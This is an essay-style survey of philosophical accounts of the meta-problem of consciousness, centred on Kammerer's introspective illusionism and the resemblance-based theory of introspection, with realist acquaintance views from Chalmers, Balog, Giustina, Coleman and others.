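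A minute later, it appears to Anna that she is in pain. For this to appear to her, she must be in whichever of her possible states most resembles being in pain. That state is being in pain itself, so if it appears to her that she is in pain, she is.

Suppose a curator has to represent any object you name with the item in her collection that most resembles it. She can use a still life to represent an apple without owning an apple. But if you name the still life, nothing resembles it more than the still life itself, so she can't represent it this way unless she has it.

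Conversely, if Anna is in pain, she is in a state that resembles pain as closely as anything could, so it appears to her that she is in pain. The naive theory thus implies two things Descartes famously believed, that introspective appearances are never false and that no experience goes unnoticed by the person who has it. Kammerer uses the second to explain the sense of presentation. Anna's pain seems present to her because the naive theory represents every pain as making itself appear.

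This does not protect her beliefs about her body. People who have lost a leg sometimes feel pain in the missing foot, and nobody finds it hard to accept that the foot only seems to be there. The foot, like the apple, is not an experience, so it can seem to be there when it isn't.

Some philosophers deny that there are any introspective appearances. They object that if Anna tries to attend to the way her experience of the apple appears to her, she finds only the experience. *The illusion of conscious experience* argues that the naive theory predicts this. On that theory, the features that make her experience resemble an apple also make it resemble itself, so she should be unable to find separate features by which the experience appears to her.

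### Why strong illusionism sounds contradictory

A strong illusionist tells Anna that she is not in pain, although it seems to her that she is. If she understands "seems" in the naive way, this is a contradiction, because pain can seem present to her only if she is in pain. But she can accept without contradiction that an apple only seems to be there, or that apples lack the simple redness they seem to have. This is Kammerer's answer to the resistance problem, and it accounts for the contrast with colour that theories of simplified self-description could not explain.

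Kammerer thinks illusionists can avoid the contradiction by using "seems" in another sense. In this functional sense, something seems to a person to be the case if she has a momentary disposition to believe it that her other beliefs can't remove. Anna can have such a disposition to believe that she is in pain without being in pain. Kammerer therefore holds that we are not conscious, and that we seem to be conscious in the functional sense but not in the naive sense. The last claim sounds bizarre, but it follows from the claim that we are not conscious, because seeming to be conscious in the naive sense would require an experience.

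Because the module works independently of what people believe, even convinced illusionists should still have the impression that they are conscious. That impression would then be what Kammerer, in the abstract of a 2022 article on PhilPeople, calls a "rich" illusion, in which an incorrect representation becomes active and reasoning can't penetrate it. The theory therefore explains, as it is required to, why the sense of acquaintance survives reflection.

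Kammerer's explanation also avoids a weakness of Schwarz's view, which implies that people are certain about their experiences. The naive theory rules out misleading evidence about one's own experiences, but not careless judgments, so the student who mistook an icicle for a razor can admit that he judged badly. According to Kammerer, people can't intuitively accept that someone could respond sensibly to her evidence and still be wrong about whether she has experiences at all. He suggests that this is why realists joke that illusionists must be mad, insincere or zombies.

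The mechanism doesn't require illusionism, and realists could accept it as an account of how we think about experiences we really have. Kammerer adds illusionism because he takes "phenomenal consciousness" to express the naive concept, and thinks nothing satisfies it. He acknowledges in a note that a weak illusionist could use the same mechanism and say that consciousness exists without satisfying this concept. The choice between these views depends partly on how one defines consciousness, a problem he returned to in 2025. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a definition that includes problematic features makes illusionism attractive but may misrepresent what realists believe, while a definition without them seems to make illusionism unattractive.

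### Why a mind might represent evidence this way

TCE theory describes the content of introspection but does little to explain why minds would have it. Kammerer tries to explain this in three steps in his other 2019 article, on the evidential approach.

First, a sophisticated mind should be able to represent evidence as well as beliefs and desires. Suppose Ben is looking at a wax apple and doesn't know it is wax. If Anna can represent his evidence, she can predict that he will think the apple is real and see that his mistake is reasonable. This ability also helps her share evidence with others and decide what to believe herself.

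Second, such a mind should distinguish evidence that depends on its beliefs from evidence that does not. Anna's senses keep indicating an apple whatever she believes or decides. Kammerer calls such evidence passive. By contrast, he represents his belief that his name is François as one he has without further support. He can easily suppose that he is dreaming and that his name is really Jean-Pierre.

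The third step concerns how Anna represents her evidence for the claim that she has passive evidence of an apple. Kammerer considers four possibilities. If the claim rests on her other beliefs, or on nothing, then whether she should accept it depends on what she believes, although the passive evidence itself does not. She could then think both that she should believe there is an apple and that she should believe she shouldn't, which is an unstable position. If the claim rests on another passive state, she needs a further state to support that one, and the chain is either endless or circular. The simplest option is to treat the passive state as evidence for itself.

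Chalmers had made a similar suggestion, arguing that a mind needs somewhere to stop when it gives reasons. Kammerer replies that unsupported beliefs, such as the one about his name, would work as stopping points. In his view, what matters is a stable conception of evidence that doesn't depend on belief.

These steps explain why a mind would treat its experiences as evidence for themselves, but Kammerer says that this is not yet a sense of acquaintance. To explain that sense, he proposes an "evidence-by-resemblance mechanism", which follows the rule that a passive state is evidence for whatever it most resembles. Everything resembles itself perfectly, so the rule makes every passive state evidence for itself without a special clause. The mechanism needs only sensory representations and basic concepts of evidence and resemblance, which a complex mind would probably have anyway.

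The design argument gives a good reason for introspection to treat experiences and background beliefs differently, which is one of the hardest requirements to meet. It is less clear which other mental states introspection should treat like experiences. Kammerer notes that the systems responsible for memory and for understanding language also produce results that people can't control, but he sets them aside. Someone who overhears a sentence in her own language can't help understanding it. If her understanding counts as passive evidence, we might expect her to have a sense of acquaintance with it too. Some philosophers would welcome this consequence, but TCE theory covers only the introspection of perceptual experiences and leaves open whether there are other kinds of experience.

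### How far the mechanism explains revelation

Kammerer thinks the sense of revelation is a by-product of the same rule. Anna's evidence that she is in pain must be a passive state, and by the rule it must be the passive state that most resembles her pain. It is therefore exactly the same kind of state as the pain, and her pain must be exactly as her evidence presents it. This applies only to her own experiences. Her evidence about Ben's pain can depend on her beliefs about why he is groaning, so she can easily suppose that it misleads her.

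This would also explain why experience seems non-physical. Vision represents redness as a simple quality, and the naive theory represents Anna's experience as resembling something with that quality. Anna can accept that an apple's redness isn't as it looks, but she can't accept this about her experience, because according to the naive theory an experience is always as it appears.

The argument shows more clearly why Anna's evidence can't misrepresent her pain than why it would show her everything about it. A detective with the murder weapon on her desk has the weapon itself as evidence, but she may not know much about it. Kammerer could reply that a state resembles itself in every respect, so by the rule every aspect of the pain should appear, and if no nerve cells appear, the pain doesn't involve any. But Anna's experience of the apple resembles only its visible surface, and she doesn't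 take it to show her the core. To produce a sense of revelation, the module would have to treat an experience as resembling itself completely, and also treat complete resemblance as making a thing fully apparent. This explanation is more specific than those the other theories offer, but it requires more than the simple rule.

### Chalmers's objection

Kammerer first published a solution to the resistance problem in 2016. In that version, the naive theory implied that a false appearance of something must be experientially just like a correct appearance of it. Chalmers (2018) explains the idea in terms of illusions. If an illusion of something is a state that affects us just as correctly perceiving it would, although it isn't there, then an illusion of pain is impossible, because one way correctly perceiving a pain affects us is that we have the pain.

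Chalmers accepts that this explains some of the resistance, since people often argue that illusionism is incoherent in this way. But he thinks one can easily define "illusion" to avoid the problem. He also objects that people equally resist the claim that nobody has any conscious experiences, which doesn't use the concept of an illusion.

Kammerer changed the theory because he came to think that the 2016 assumption about false appearances could seem arbitrary and did not predict that experiences always make themselves apparent. The resemblance principle implies both claims. It was already in his 2016 doctoral dissertation, so the two versions overlapped. His 2018 article on the resistance problem mainly criticised Graziano and Pereboom and did not propose another mechanism. The new version is also more clearly topic-neutral, because "from an experiential point of view" uses the notion that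 needs explaining, while "evidence", "passive" and "resembles" do not.

Replacing "illusion" with "appearance" does not by itself answer Chalmers, because "Nobody has ever been in pain" contains neither word. That statement is also not contradictory on the naive theory, which allows for a world containing only stones. But Anna has to consider it while her brain represents her as being in pain and as having evidence of pain that can't mislead. If someone tells her there is no apple on the table, she can suppose her evidence misled her, but she can't suppose this if someone tells her she is not in pain. The later versions can therefore explain why the statement seems obviously false, even though it isn't contradictory.

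Chalmers's point about definitions is harder to answer. He presumably understands Kammerer's functional sense of "seems", and he still finds illusionism incredible. *The illusion of conscious experience* predicts that someone who uses only the functional sense should find illusionism about as strange as the claim that apples lack simple redness. Kammerer adds that it is not easy to stop using the naive concept. That is plausible if the concept belongs to an automatic system, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because anyone who still resists illusionism may have slipped back into the naive concept. Researchers could partly test the theory by teaching people the functional sense and checking whether illusionism then makes more sense to them, even if they still think it is false.

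Kammerer's aims have not changed since. Closer to Truth's *Kammerer’s Introspective Illusionism* quotes him in 2025 as wanting a theory of introspection that explains both why consciousness seems to exist and why we can't make intuitive sense of its being an illusion. Chalmers argues that illusionism, even if coherent, must be false because we obviously have experiences. Kammerer replied in 2022 that this premise can have the support the argument needs only if one assumes from the start that illusionists are wrong.

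### The evidence for an innate theory

Kammerer acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for TCE theory. He describes it as speculative psychology meant to show how our resistance to illusionism could arise, and calls the evidence-by-resemblance mechanism "highly speculative". A simple software agent partly based on his ideas shows that a machine can follow this kind of reasoning, but not that people do.

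Kammerer's main support for the resemblance principle is historical. Aristotle and Epicurus both explained perception by something like resemblance, and Epicurus held that objects give off thin likenesses of themselves. Kammerer takes the recurrence of this idea to show that it is intuitive. But philosophers read one another, and Aristotle influenced most medieval theories in the West, so these are not independent cases.

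There is better evidence that children have some innate understanding of minds. In an experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-old infants appeared to attribute false beliefs to other people. The psychologist Alan Leslie thinks that this result, if correct, strongly supports the existence of a specialised mechanism that matures during the second year of life. Other psychologists have suggested that more general mental processes could explain the infants' behaviour.

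An experiment with older children comes closer to Kammerer's first principle. *I know you see it wrong!* reports that 33 preschool children looked at objects through distorting lenses that made a small one look large and a large one look small. The children then predicted, significantly better than chance, what a person who didn't know about the lenses would do. So young children can understand that things may appear falsely to someone else and that this will affect how that person acts.

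Neither experiment is about resemblance, and neither shows that children treat experiences differently from objects. A more direct test would be to find out whether children who understand that an apple can look bigger than it is also accept that someone could seem to herself to be in pain without being in pain. Kammerer's theory predicts that they would find this much harder to accept than the claim about the apple, and that the difference would appear without teaching and in every culture. If it appeared only in people who had learned certain ways of talking about the mind, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

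An innate module also makes it hard to allow for people who lack the sense of acquaintance. Irvine raises this difficulty for all explanations based on deep-seated features of the mind. Kammerer can say that some of these people have learned to think in other terms, as he believes illusionists can, but this doesn't explain how someone could never have had the sense.

### Whether the theory explains the sense or restates it

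Kammerer derives the claim that introspection can't mislead from a general rule about how things appear, which applies to apples as well as pains. If the module simply contained this claim, one could fairly complain that Kammerer had only described the sense of acquaintance again and moved it into a module, by saying that people have it because their brains represent them as acquainted with their experiences.

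Kammerer says in a note that the derivation would also work with any relation other than resemblance that met certain conditions. One is that whatever state makes an experience appear must be an experience of the same type, but this already amounts to the claim that introspective appearances are never false. Another is that every experience must stand in the relation to experiences of its own type, which amounts to the claim that experiences always make themselves apparent. A theory that started from an unfamiliar relation defined by these conditions would be restating what it was meant to explain. Resemblance avoids this because people already have the concept for other purposes, and it happens to meet the conditions.

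Much therefore depends on whether the brain represents evidence by resemblance, and the design argument doesn't settle this. A mind could instead keep a list recording that one state is evidence for an apple and for itself, another for a loud noise and for itself, and so on. Such a mind would treat its experiences as evidence for themselves without implying that they could never differ from how they appear. Kammerer accepts that evolution could have met the same need in other ways. In 2023 he and Keith Frankish proposed a research programme on the forms that introspection could take in natural or artificial minds, and comparing such designs could show whether resemblance has any advantage over a list. If it has none, the design argument explains why experiences seem to be evidence for themselves, but leaves it largely to chance that they also seem to show us their whole nature.

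## The view that we really are acquainted with our experiences

Kammerer thinks the brain represents people as acquainted with their experiences although they are not. Many realists think this representation is largely accurate. On their view, Anna's pain seems present to her because it is present, much as a tree usually seems to be in front of her because one is there. This answer isn't topic-neutral, so it can't by itself solve the meta-problem as Chalmers poses it. Realists also have to say what acquaintance is and how it leads people to judge that they have it. Some take acquaintance to be a basic feature of the mind, while others try to explain it in physical terms.

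### Acquaintance with a virtual world

In *On the Meta-Problem*, Levine (2019) says that the way to understand both consciousness and the meta-problem is to work out what acquaintance is and what we are acquainted with. He thinks that to have an experience is to be acquainted with a virtual world of objects and properties. When Anna looks at a tomato, she is acquainted with something red and round, and she could be acquainted with the same thing if she were dreaming.

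Levine admits that this view leaves a mystery. A theory of consciousness needs evidence about experience, but Anna's virtual world contains tomatoes and colours, not experiences. Someone who knows a city only through a webcam can learn a lot about its streets without learning anything about the camera. If Anna's experience works like this, it isn't clear how she finds out that she is acquainted with anything.

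Closer To Truth quotes Levine as saying that people learn of their acquaintance with things when they consciously think about their experiences. One possible solution is that conscious thoughts have an experience of their own, so that Anna could be acquainted with what she thinks about her experience as well as with the tomato. One of the main arguments for such experiences, from David Pitt, is that nothing else could explain how people know what they are thinking. But Levine replies in *Cognitive Phenomenology* that this argument works only if one already assumes that people know their thoughts by experiencing them.

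Williford, in *From self-representation to self-acquaintance*, argues that people are also acquainted with something in themselves. Suppose a man hallucinates a pink cloud and then a purple one, and notices a difference. Since there are no clouds, Williford concludes that the difference must be between the man's own representations, and that the man is acquainted with it. If he only represented the difference in a further conscious state, the same question would arise about that state. Levine could answer that the virtual clouds differ, but he would then have to explain how anyone can be acquainted with a cloud that doesn't exist. Illusionists would reject an earlier step in the argument. They could say that the man's brain may represent two different clouds without anything in him having the qualities he seems to notice, just as a novelist can describe two different castles that don't exist.

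### Chalmers's property F

Chalmers tentatively favours a view that avoids this difficulty. He thinks that Anna's experience acquaints her with redness and that she is also acquainted with the experience itself, so she doesn't have to discover it in some other way. He doesn't think this awareness can be reduced to anything in the brain. But he expects the brain to have a corresponding structure, in which some states represent the world and introspection represents those states in a simple way, or at least tends to.

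Chalmers would like to find the property that makes introspection represent a state as simple awareness, and he calls it F. Suppose that Anna and her cat are both watching a bird, and that the visual states of both have F. Anna can introspect, so her brain represents her state as a simple awareness of colours and movement. The cat may have no system for introspection, in which case nothing represents its state, but the state still has F. F would therefore play a key part in explaining Anna's judgments, and Chalmers thinks it would be a strong candidate for the physical basis of consciousness.

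Chalmers doesn't know what F is. In the 1990s he argued in effect that any state that carries information has it. But the belief that Paris is in France carries information too, and he has since accepted that F may have to be narrower. Schwarz's and Kammerer's theories suggest candidates, although neither philosopher offers them for this purpose. F could be the property of being a sensory signal that the system treats as certain, or of being evidence that doesn't depend on what the person believes. Background beliefs have neither property. Until somebody identifies F, the proposal is more an outline of a solution than a solution. It is also unclear what acquaintance adds if F already explains why people judge that they have it, although Chalmers is attracted to the idea that consciousness itself causes such judgments.

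Chalmers also uses acquaintance to explain how we know that we are conscious. He argued in *The Conscious Mind* that a reliable connection between experiences and beliefs would not be enough, because we are certain that we are conscious and nobody could be certain that the connection was working. Tim Bayne objected that acquaintance has the same problem, because a person could be acquainted with her pain and still wonder whether she was acquainted with it or merely reliably connected to it. If Bayne is right, acquaintance alone doesn't explain why people are certain that they are conscious.

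### Giustina's case against self-representation

Chalmers suggests that a good theory would combine representation of the world with self-representation, in which a conscious state represents itself. Giustina argues in *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism* that acquaintance should replace self-representation. She starts with what it is like to eat strawberries. The experience has a particular taste, and it is also an experience *for* the person eating. Theories that say a state is conscious because it represents something in the world explain at most the taste.

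On other theories, a state is conscious if a second state represents it. Giustina objects that a representation can be wrong or have no object. Someone could then seem to feel a tickle while feeling nothing, or while feeling a pain. Giustina thinks this is impossible, although someone may mistakenly judge that a pain is a tickle. The naive theory that Kammerer describes also implies that this is impossible, but he takes that to be a fact about how people think of experience, not about experience itself.

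Uriah Kriegel's theory of self-representation rules out such errors by letting an experience's representation of itself determine what the experience is like. If your experience represents itself as representing a strawberry, it tastes of strawberry to you, even if it actually represents a banana. Giustina objects that what the experience represents then makes no difference to how it tastes. The taste would also give you information about your experience rather than about the fruit in your mouth, and you could be wrong about what your experience represents. And you would learn nothing by being aware of the taste, because your awareness would have created it.

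Kriegel answers that fruit normally causes the right representation, which in turn normally causes the right self-representation. Giustina grants that this may keep people in touch with the world, but says self-representation adds another stage at which errors can occur. On her account, the representation of a strawberry determines the taste, and acquaintance makes the taste conscious. She accepts the implication that a state can have a strawberry-like quality without being conscious. She also holds that nobody can be acquainted with something that isn't there and that nothing comes between a person and what she is acquainted with, so false appearances are impossible. In *Acquaintance and the Qualitative Character of Conscious Intentional States*, Giustina (2023) distinguishes her project from naive realism, which holds that perception acquaints us with objects around us.

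Kriegel's main complaint is that acquaintance is mysterious. He argues that it would be the only mental relation that guarantees truth or existence without depending on one that doesn't. Knowing something, for example, requires believing it, and beliefs can be false. Giustina replies that such a principle can at most break a tie between equally good theories. She adds that Kriegel's own relation, self-representation, is just as unusual. The sentence "This sentence is about books" represents itself, but it isn't conscious. Kriegel can exclude it because it means something only when someone interprets it. But he also thinks that only conscious states represent things without needing interpretation, so his theory, too, relies on something that occurs nowhere else.

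Giustina makes a good case against Kriegel, but it doesn't help much with the meta-problem. She wants to explain consciousness, not judgments about it, and she relies on the intuition that experiences are always as they appear. She acknowledges that her argument depends on intuitions like this one, but anyone working on the meta-problem has to explain that intuition rather than assume it.

### Thoughts that contain experiences

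Some philosophers argue for dualism from the knowledge that Mary seems to gain when she first sees red, while others account for it within physicalism. Chalmers maps these positions in *Reflections on Phenomenal Concepts* and puts himself among those who argue from such knowledge to dualism by appealing to awareness. The physicalists appeal to concepts, an approach known as the phenomenal concept strategy, which goes back to a 1990 paper by Brian Loar. A phenomenal concept is one we use to think of an experience by what it is like to have it. According to the strategy, these concepts are so different from physical ones that nobody could deduce facts about pain from facts about nerve cells, even though pain is a process in nerve cells. On this view, Mary already knew every fact about seeing red, and when she leaves her room she gains a new way of thinking about one of them.

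Balog says these concepts are special because they contain the experiences they refer to, much as the sentence "The word *tomato* has six letters" contains the word it is about. When Anna thinks about her present pain in terms of how it feels, her thought contains the pain, but it doesn't when she thinks about the pain as a process in her nerve cells. Balog thinks the two ways of thinking therefore rely on mental mechanisms that are completely isolated from each other, and that this is why no description of the brain seems to explain the pain.

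Her account also gives physicalists a version of acquaintance. Anna's thought shares the felt character of her pain, so the pain is present in her awareness of it. Balog thinks this shared character explains both presentation and revelation, and that it requires nothing non-physical. But it explains presentation better than revelation. If Anna's thought contains her pain, she can't have the thought without being in pain. But if pain is a process in nerve cells, her thought also contains that process, and she still learns nothing about nerve cells from it. A physicalist therefore has to say that the thought shows Anna how the pain feels but not everything that it is. If people have the impression that introspection shows them everything about their experiences, that impression is partly mistaken, and Balog needs to explain the mistake.

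### Papineau and the fallacy behind dualism

David Papineau has defended a similar account of phenomenal concepts, but he explains differently why consciousness puzzles people. Chalmers has argued for decades that consciousness poses a hard problem because nobody can deduce facts about experience from physical facts. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, notes that, surprisingly, Chalmers doesn't list this gap as a possible source of the problem intuitions. Papineau thinks he is right to leave it out, because many other facts also seem impossible to deduce from physics but don't cause the same perplexity. Some philosophers reply that those other gaps are shallower, but if experts can't agree about this, ordinary people's puzzlement probably doesn't come from sensing the difference.

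According to Papineau, people are puzzled because they start out convinced that the mind and the brain are two things. Even asking how the brain "gives rise to" experience assumes this. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water. Levine, who in 1983 attributed the puzzlement to the explanatory gap, later came to agree with Papineau.

Papineau still has to explain why people are dualists. In 1993 he blamed what he called the antipathetic fallacy. John Ruskin had used "pathetic fallacy" for poets' habit of attributing feelings to storms and rocks, and Papineau thinks we make the opposite mistake when we refuse to attribute feelings to brains. When Anna imagines a pain, her thought contains something like the pain. When she thinks about nerve cells, it doesn't, so she concludes that the nerve cells leave out the feeling. This doesn't follow, because a thought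 can be about a pain without containing anything like it.

Chalmers considers this one of the least promising explanations, because philosophers usually have no trouble distinguishing a thing from a way of thinking about it. He also cites a counterexample from Pär Sundström, who considers the claim that pain is his brother's least favourite state. Thinking of something as "my brother's least favourite state" doesn't hurt either, so the fallacy should make this claim as hard to accept as the claim that pain is a brain process, yet nobody has trouble accepting it. A defender of the fallacy might answer that only the claim about the brain is meant as an account of what pain is. The claims do differ in this way, but the difference matters only if people think they already know what pain is, and then the sense of revelation would explain their resistance rather than the fallacy.

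Papineau answered Sundström in 2011, and Kammerer criticised his answer in 2018. Papineau has become open to other explanations and listed six of them in 2019, so his case no longer depends on the fallacy.

He also objects to Chalmers classifying physicalists who believe in experience as weak illusionists and saying that they leave the hard problem untouched. Papineau replies that if the hard problem consists of dualist intuitions, physicalists can say the intuitions are false. If it consists of the gap between physical and phenomenal facts, they can accept the gap and deny that it shows experiences are non-physical. Balog compares the label to calling compatibilists, who think free will is possible in a deterministic world, "free will illusionists". Papineau is right to separate the gap from the intuitions, and the meta-problem concerns only the intuitions. But saying that people are intuitive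 dualists only describes one of those intuitions, and he leaves its explanation to further research.

### Chalmers's dilemma for the physicalists

Chalmers published his main objection to the phenomenal concept strategy in 2007. The strategy uses features of phenomenal concepts to explain why Mary learns something and why no physical account seems to explain pain. Whatever these features are, Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person who lacks them. If we can, the physical facts don't explain the features, so physicalists have replaced one gap with another. If we can't, a person's zombie twin must have the features too. But the twin has no pain and doesn't know what pain is like, so the features they share can't explain how the person knows.

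Suppose we think of an experience simply as "this state". We can easily see how a physical system could refer to its own states in this way, but Chalmers says this concept is too thin, because you can point to a state without learning anything about its nature. A concept that contains the feeling of pain is rich enough to explain what we know. But physicalists then have to explain the feeling, which was the original difficulty.

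Balog answers that whether a physical explanation is possible depends on how one describes the concept. If one describes Anna's concept as containing the feeling of pain, no physical explanation will seem adequate. The strategy predicts this, because the description itself uses a phenomenal concept. If one describes the same concept as containing a process in nerve cells, physicists and biologists could in principle explain it. A physicalist thinks these are two descriptions of one thing, and the same goes for Anna's knowledge of her pain.

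This answer shows that the physicalists' position is consistent, but neither description alone provides everything Chalmers asks for. The physical one doesn't make it clear why Anna knows what pain is like, and the phenomenal one doesn't explain her knowledge physically. Chalmers and Balog also disagree about zombies. Chalmers objected that an earlier analysis of hers made "Zombie Chalmers" right in the zombie world. He thought that "Zombie Dennett", the double of the philosopher who denies that there is a hard problem, is clearly the one who is right there.

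The dilemma is less of a threat to physicalists who only want to solve the meta-problem, because Chalmers aimed it at those who think that Mary really learns something. Solving the meta-problem only requires explaining why people think she does, and Chalmers allows that phenomenal concepts might help. But he finds most accounts of these concepts too thin even for this purpose. The yogis in Balog's thought experiment make this worry more serious for her. They also pick out their brain states by having them, yet they find nothing puzzling about them. So having a state present in one's thought isn't enough to cause puzzlement, and Balog has to say that the puzzlement comes from the state's felt character.

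### Coleman's natural acquaintance

Sam Coleman, in *Natural Acquaintance*, also thinks that acquaintance could be physical, but doesn't explain it through concepts. He asks readers to imagine standing so close to a purple canvas that purple fills their view. They are aware of the purple without being aware of it through anything else, and would be even if they had no concept of purple. He counts this as a basic kind of knowledge because it rules out possibilities that were open before they looked, such as the colour being green or blue.

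Like Giustina, Coleman thinks that theories on which one state makes another conscious by representing it can't account for acquaintance. He keeps the two states but gives up the representation. In a version he published in 2015, the state that makes the other conscious contains it, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes, and so can't occur without it. A purely physical brain could have this structure, and a non-physical mind might too, so Coleman concludes that physicalists and dualists can both accept acquaintance.

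Coleman accepts revelation only with qualifications. An academic with a deadline may feel stressed all day but notice only the edge of the feeling until she attends to it fully at bedtime. Coleman argues that it is the same feeling throughout, since it makes her forgetful and snappy in the same way, so during the day she is acquainted with it without being aware of all of it. A person can also experience a quality without fully grasping its constituents, such as the red and blue in purple. If he is right, people who feel that introspection shows them the whole of an experience are often wrong, even though they really are acquainted with it.

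Coleman says he doesn't find acquaintance itself when he attends to what he is aware of. He infers it from the way colours and feelings seem present to him. Chalmers thinks we are acquainted with our experiences as well as with the qualities they present. Both philosophers believe in acquaintance and have thought hard about their own experiences, so their disagreement suggests that introspection doesn't settle what people are acquainted with.

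Realists of both kinds also have to explain how judgments about an experience can be justified. Livingston, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, argues that they share this problem with Moritz Schlick, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, who debated it in the Vienna Circle in the early twentieth century. Livingston finds it very plausible that acquaintance exists but thinks nobody yet has a good account of it. Coleman says that being acquainted with a thing puts people in a position to know truths about it, but how it does so still needs explaining. The meta-problem raises a similar question, because a realist has to show how being acquainted with a pain leads someone to judge that she is acquainted with it.

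### Whether anyone can describe the sense of acquaintance neutrally

Balog's most radical claim is that science can't solve the meta-problem as Chalmers poses it. She agrees with him that any full explanation of our puzzlement must mention the sense of acquaintance, but she thinks nobody can describe this sense in topic-neutral terms. Chalmers's descriptions of presentation and revelation are technically neutral because they don't explicitly use phenomenal concepts. Balog argues that the ideas of presence and revelation are still essentially phenomenal, and that they don't connect with the functions and structures that scientists study.

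Balog tests this on the yogis. She holds that everything in the account Chalmers favours except the sense of acquaintance could also be true of them, including independent concepts and apparently immediate knowledge, so only that sense would set them apart from us.

Balog also argues that neutral judgments, such as "I have a property that is hard to explain," come too late to be what we should explain. People are almost always puzzled first about pain or the look of red, and they might then agree to the neutral statement. Explaining why they agree requires explaining the original puzzlement, which they express with phenomenal concepts. Because these concepts are isolated from physical and functional ones, she thinks explaining the puzzlement faces the same explanatory gap as explaining the pain.

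Chalmers could accept Balog's conclusion without giving up the meta-problem, because he counts an explanation of why no topic-neutral account is possible as a solution. Her claim that phenomenal concepts are isolated would be such an explanation, so on this wider definition she has proposed a solution to the meta-problem rather than shown that it has none. But Chalmers could then no longer count the meta-problem among the easy problems, which was much of its appeal.

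He could also question whether the yogis differ from us only in lacking feelings. Balog says that their concepts match ours "almost exactly", but also that they admit they have no idea of the precise nature of the states these concepts pick out. People with a toothache often have the impression that they do know what it is. This difference concerns what the yogis and we judge about our own knowledge. We can state it without mentioning feelings, so a topic-neutral explanation could start from it.

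The argument about which judgment comes first isn't decisive either. Chalmers can agree that Anna is puzzled about her pain before she reaches any neutral conclusion. But each step from having the pain to stating the conclusion is also a change in how her brain processes information, and a psychologist could describe that sequence without using the word "pain".

Kammerer's theory gives the best reason to think that Balog is too pessimistic. It attributes the sense of acquaintance to a module that represents certain states as evidence for whatever they most resemble. Balog could fairly say that this leaves out the intimacy of feeling a pain, but solving the meta-problem only requires explaining why people judge that they have such intimacy. The theory may be false, but if true, it would explain many of these judgments without using phenomenal concepts. Balog can't rule out every theory of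 this kind just by claiming that presence and revelation seem phenomenal to us, since illusionists also expect them to seem so.

### What the realist accounts explain

White (2020) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain why people report it, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct. That seems right about realists who say only that people report acquaintance because they have it, since illusionists can predict the same reports. It seems less right about Chalmers's search for F, because scientists could discover that the states people find puzzling have no suitable property in common, which would count against him. But F is the topic-neutral part of his view, so finding it would not by itself show that people are acquainted with anything.

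Realists can easily explain why the sense of acquaintance survives reflection, because accurate impressions usually do. They can also explain why people give up the belief that tomatoes are red more readily than the belief that they experience red. Nobody can be acquainted with an experience that doesn't exist, but being acquainted with redness as a quality wouldn't show that any tomato is red. Dualists can treat both presentation and revelation as accurate. Physicalists can't accept that introspection shows the full nature of pain, so they have to explain part of the sense of revelation as a mistake, just as illusionists do.

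The contrast with background beliefs is harder for realists to explain. They may be right that we are acquainted with our pains and not with such beliefs, but apart from the unidentified F, they don't say what the brain does differently in the two cases. They also say little about why evolution would produce acquaintance. Coleman's point that acquaintance narrows down possibilities suggests a use for it, but Schwarz's robot does this too whenever its sensor sends a signal, and we needn't suppose that the robot is acquainted with anything.

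If everyone is acquainted with their experiences, realists also have to explain why some people say they have none. Balog thinks nobody who has seriously considered experience through introspection can doubt that it exists. She says illusionists are biased towards scientific theorising and give introspection almost no authority. This may be true of some illusionists, but Kammerer reports the same impression of acquaintance as realists do and finds it hard to make sense of how it could be false, so failing to introspect can't be why he is an illusionist.

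## Whether most people have these intuitions

Kammerer and Balog both report a strong sense of acquaintance, but both are philosophers who have spent years thinking about consciousness. Whether other people share this sense matters because the kind of explanation to look for depends on how widespread an intuition is. Biologists look for an evolved mechanism behind disgust at rotten meat because nearly everyone feels it, while historians look for the source of the superstition that thirteen is unlucky because only some people believe it.

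Most of the theories so far treat the sense of acquaintance as a widely shared human reaction, like disgust at rotten meat. Schwarz derives it from how perception works, Kammerer from an innate module, and Chalmers partly from a simplified model that every human brain presumably has. Realists think that everyone who feels pain is acquainted with it. All of these theorists should expect to find the sense in people who have never heard of the hard problem, whatever language they speak.

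### What it would mean if some people lack the intuitions

Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, asks why some people find consciousness puzzling and others don't. She thinks the difference is most likely to lie in things that vary naturally, such as styles of thinking, academic commitments, and habits of selecting and weighing information. She finds it far-fetched that people who aren't puzzled have concepts of experience with some link to their physical concepts, or that introspection gives them a better view of the underlying mechanisms, because healthy adults presumably perceive and introspect in the same basic way.

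Kammerer objected that if the causes were this shallow, people should gain and lose the intuitions easily, but some people keep them no matter how many illusionist arguments they read. Irvine replies that "shallow" only means that the causes vary from person to person. The intuitions may still be very hard to change, like an accent that people pick up from those around them and keep for life. If she is right, the fact that an intuition survives reflection is weaker evidence for an innate source than Kammerer suggests.

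Irvine also argues that realists would find variation in these intuitions hard to explain. The larger the role consciousness plays in producing the intuitions, the harder it is to see how someone could be conscious and lack them. She concludes that illusionists can accommodate variation more easily. But an illusionist who attributes the intuitions to an innate module has the same difficulty as a realist who attributes them to consciousness. Variation would therefore count against both kinds of explanation, and in favour of explanations from culture, language or training.

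Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist, and Matthias Michel, a philosopher, gave one such explanation in 2019. They think consciousness seems uniquely hard because of the history of its science. Researchers have been poor at establishing basic facts about consciousness, yet they aim for much more ambitious explanations than other scientists do, and this mismatch makes the subject look intractable. *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (Sękowski and Rorot, 2021) cites Lau and Michel's work as evidence that scientists' beliefs about experience depend on the theories they hold. Their explanation could well account for some of the pessimism among researchers. But it doesn't explain why philosophers found the mind puzzling in the seventeenth century, before there was a neuroscience of consciousness, or why pains seem more puzzling than background beliefs, which neuroscientists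 haven't explained either.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues from comparisons between languages that many have no equivalent of the English noun "experience", although all have words for feeling, seeing, thinking and knowing. If so, most people in history could not have stated the hard problem as Chalmers does, but they could have stated something close to it. For example, a child needs only the word "see" to wonder whether her brother sees green the way she sees red. Wierzbicka's evidence suggests that a general category of experience may be an invention of particular cultures, but it doesn't show whether puzzlement about consciousness is also limited to them.

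### Robots that see red

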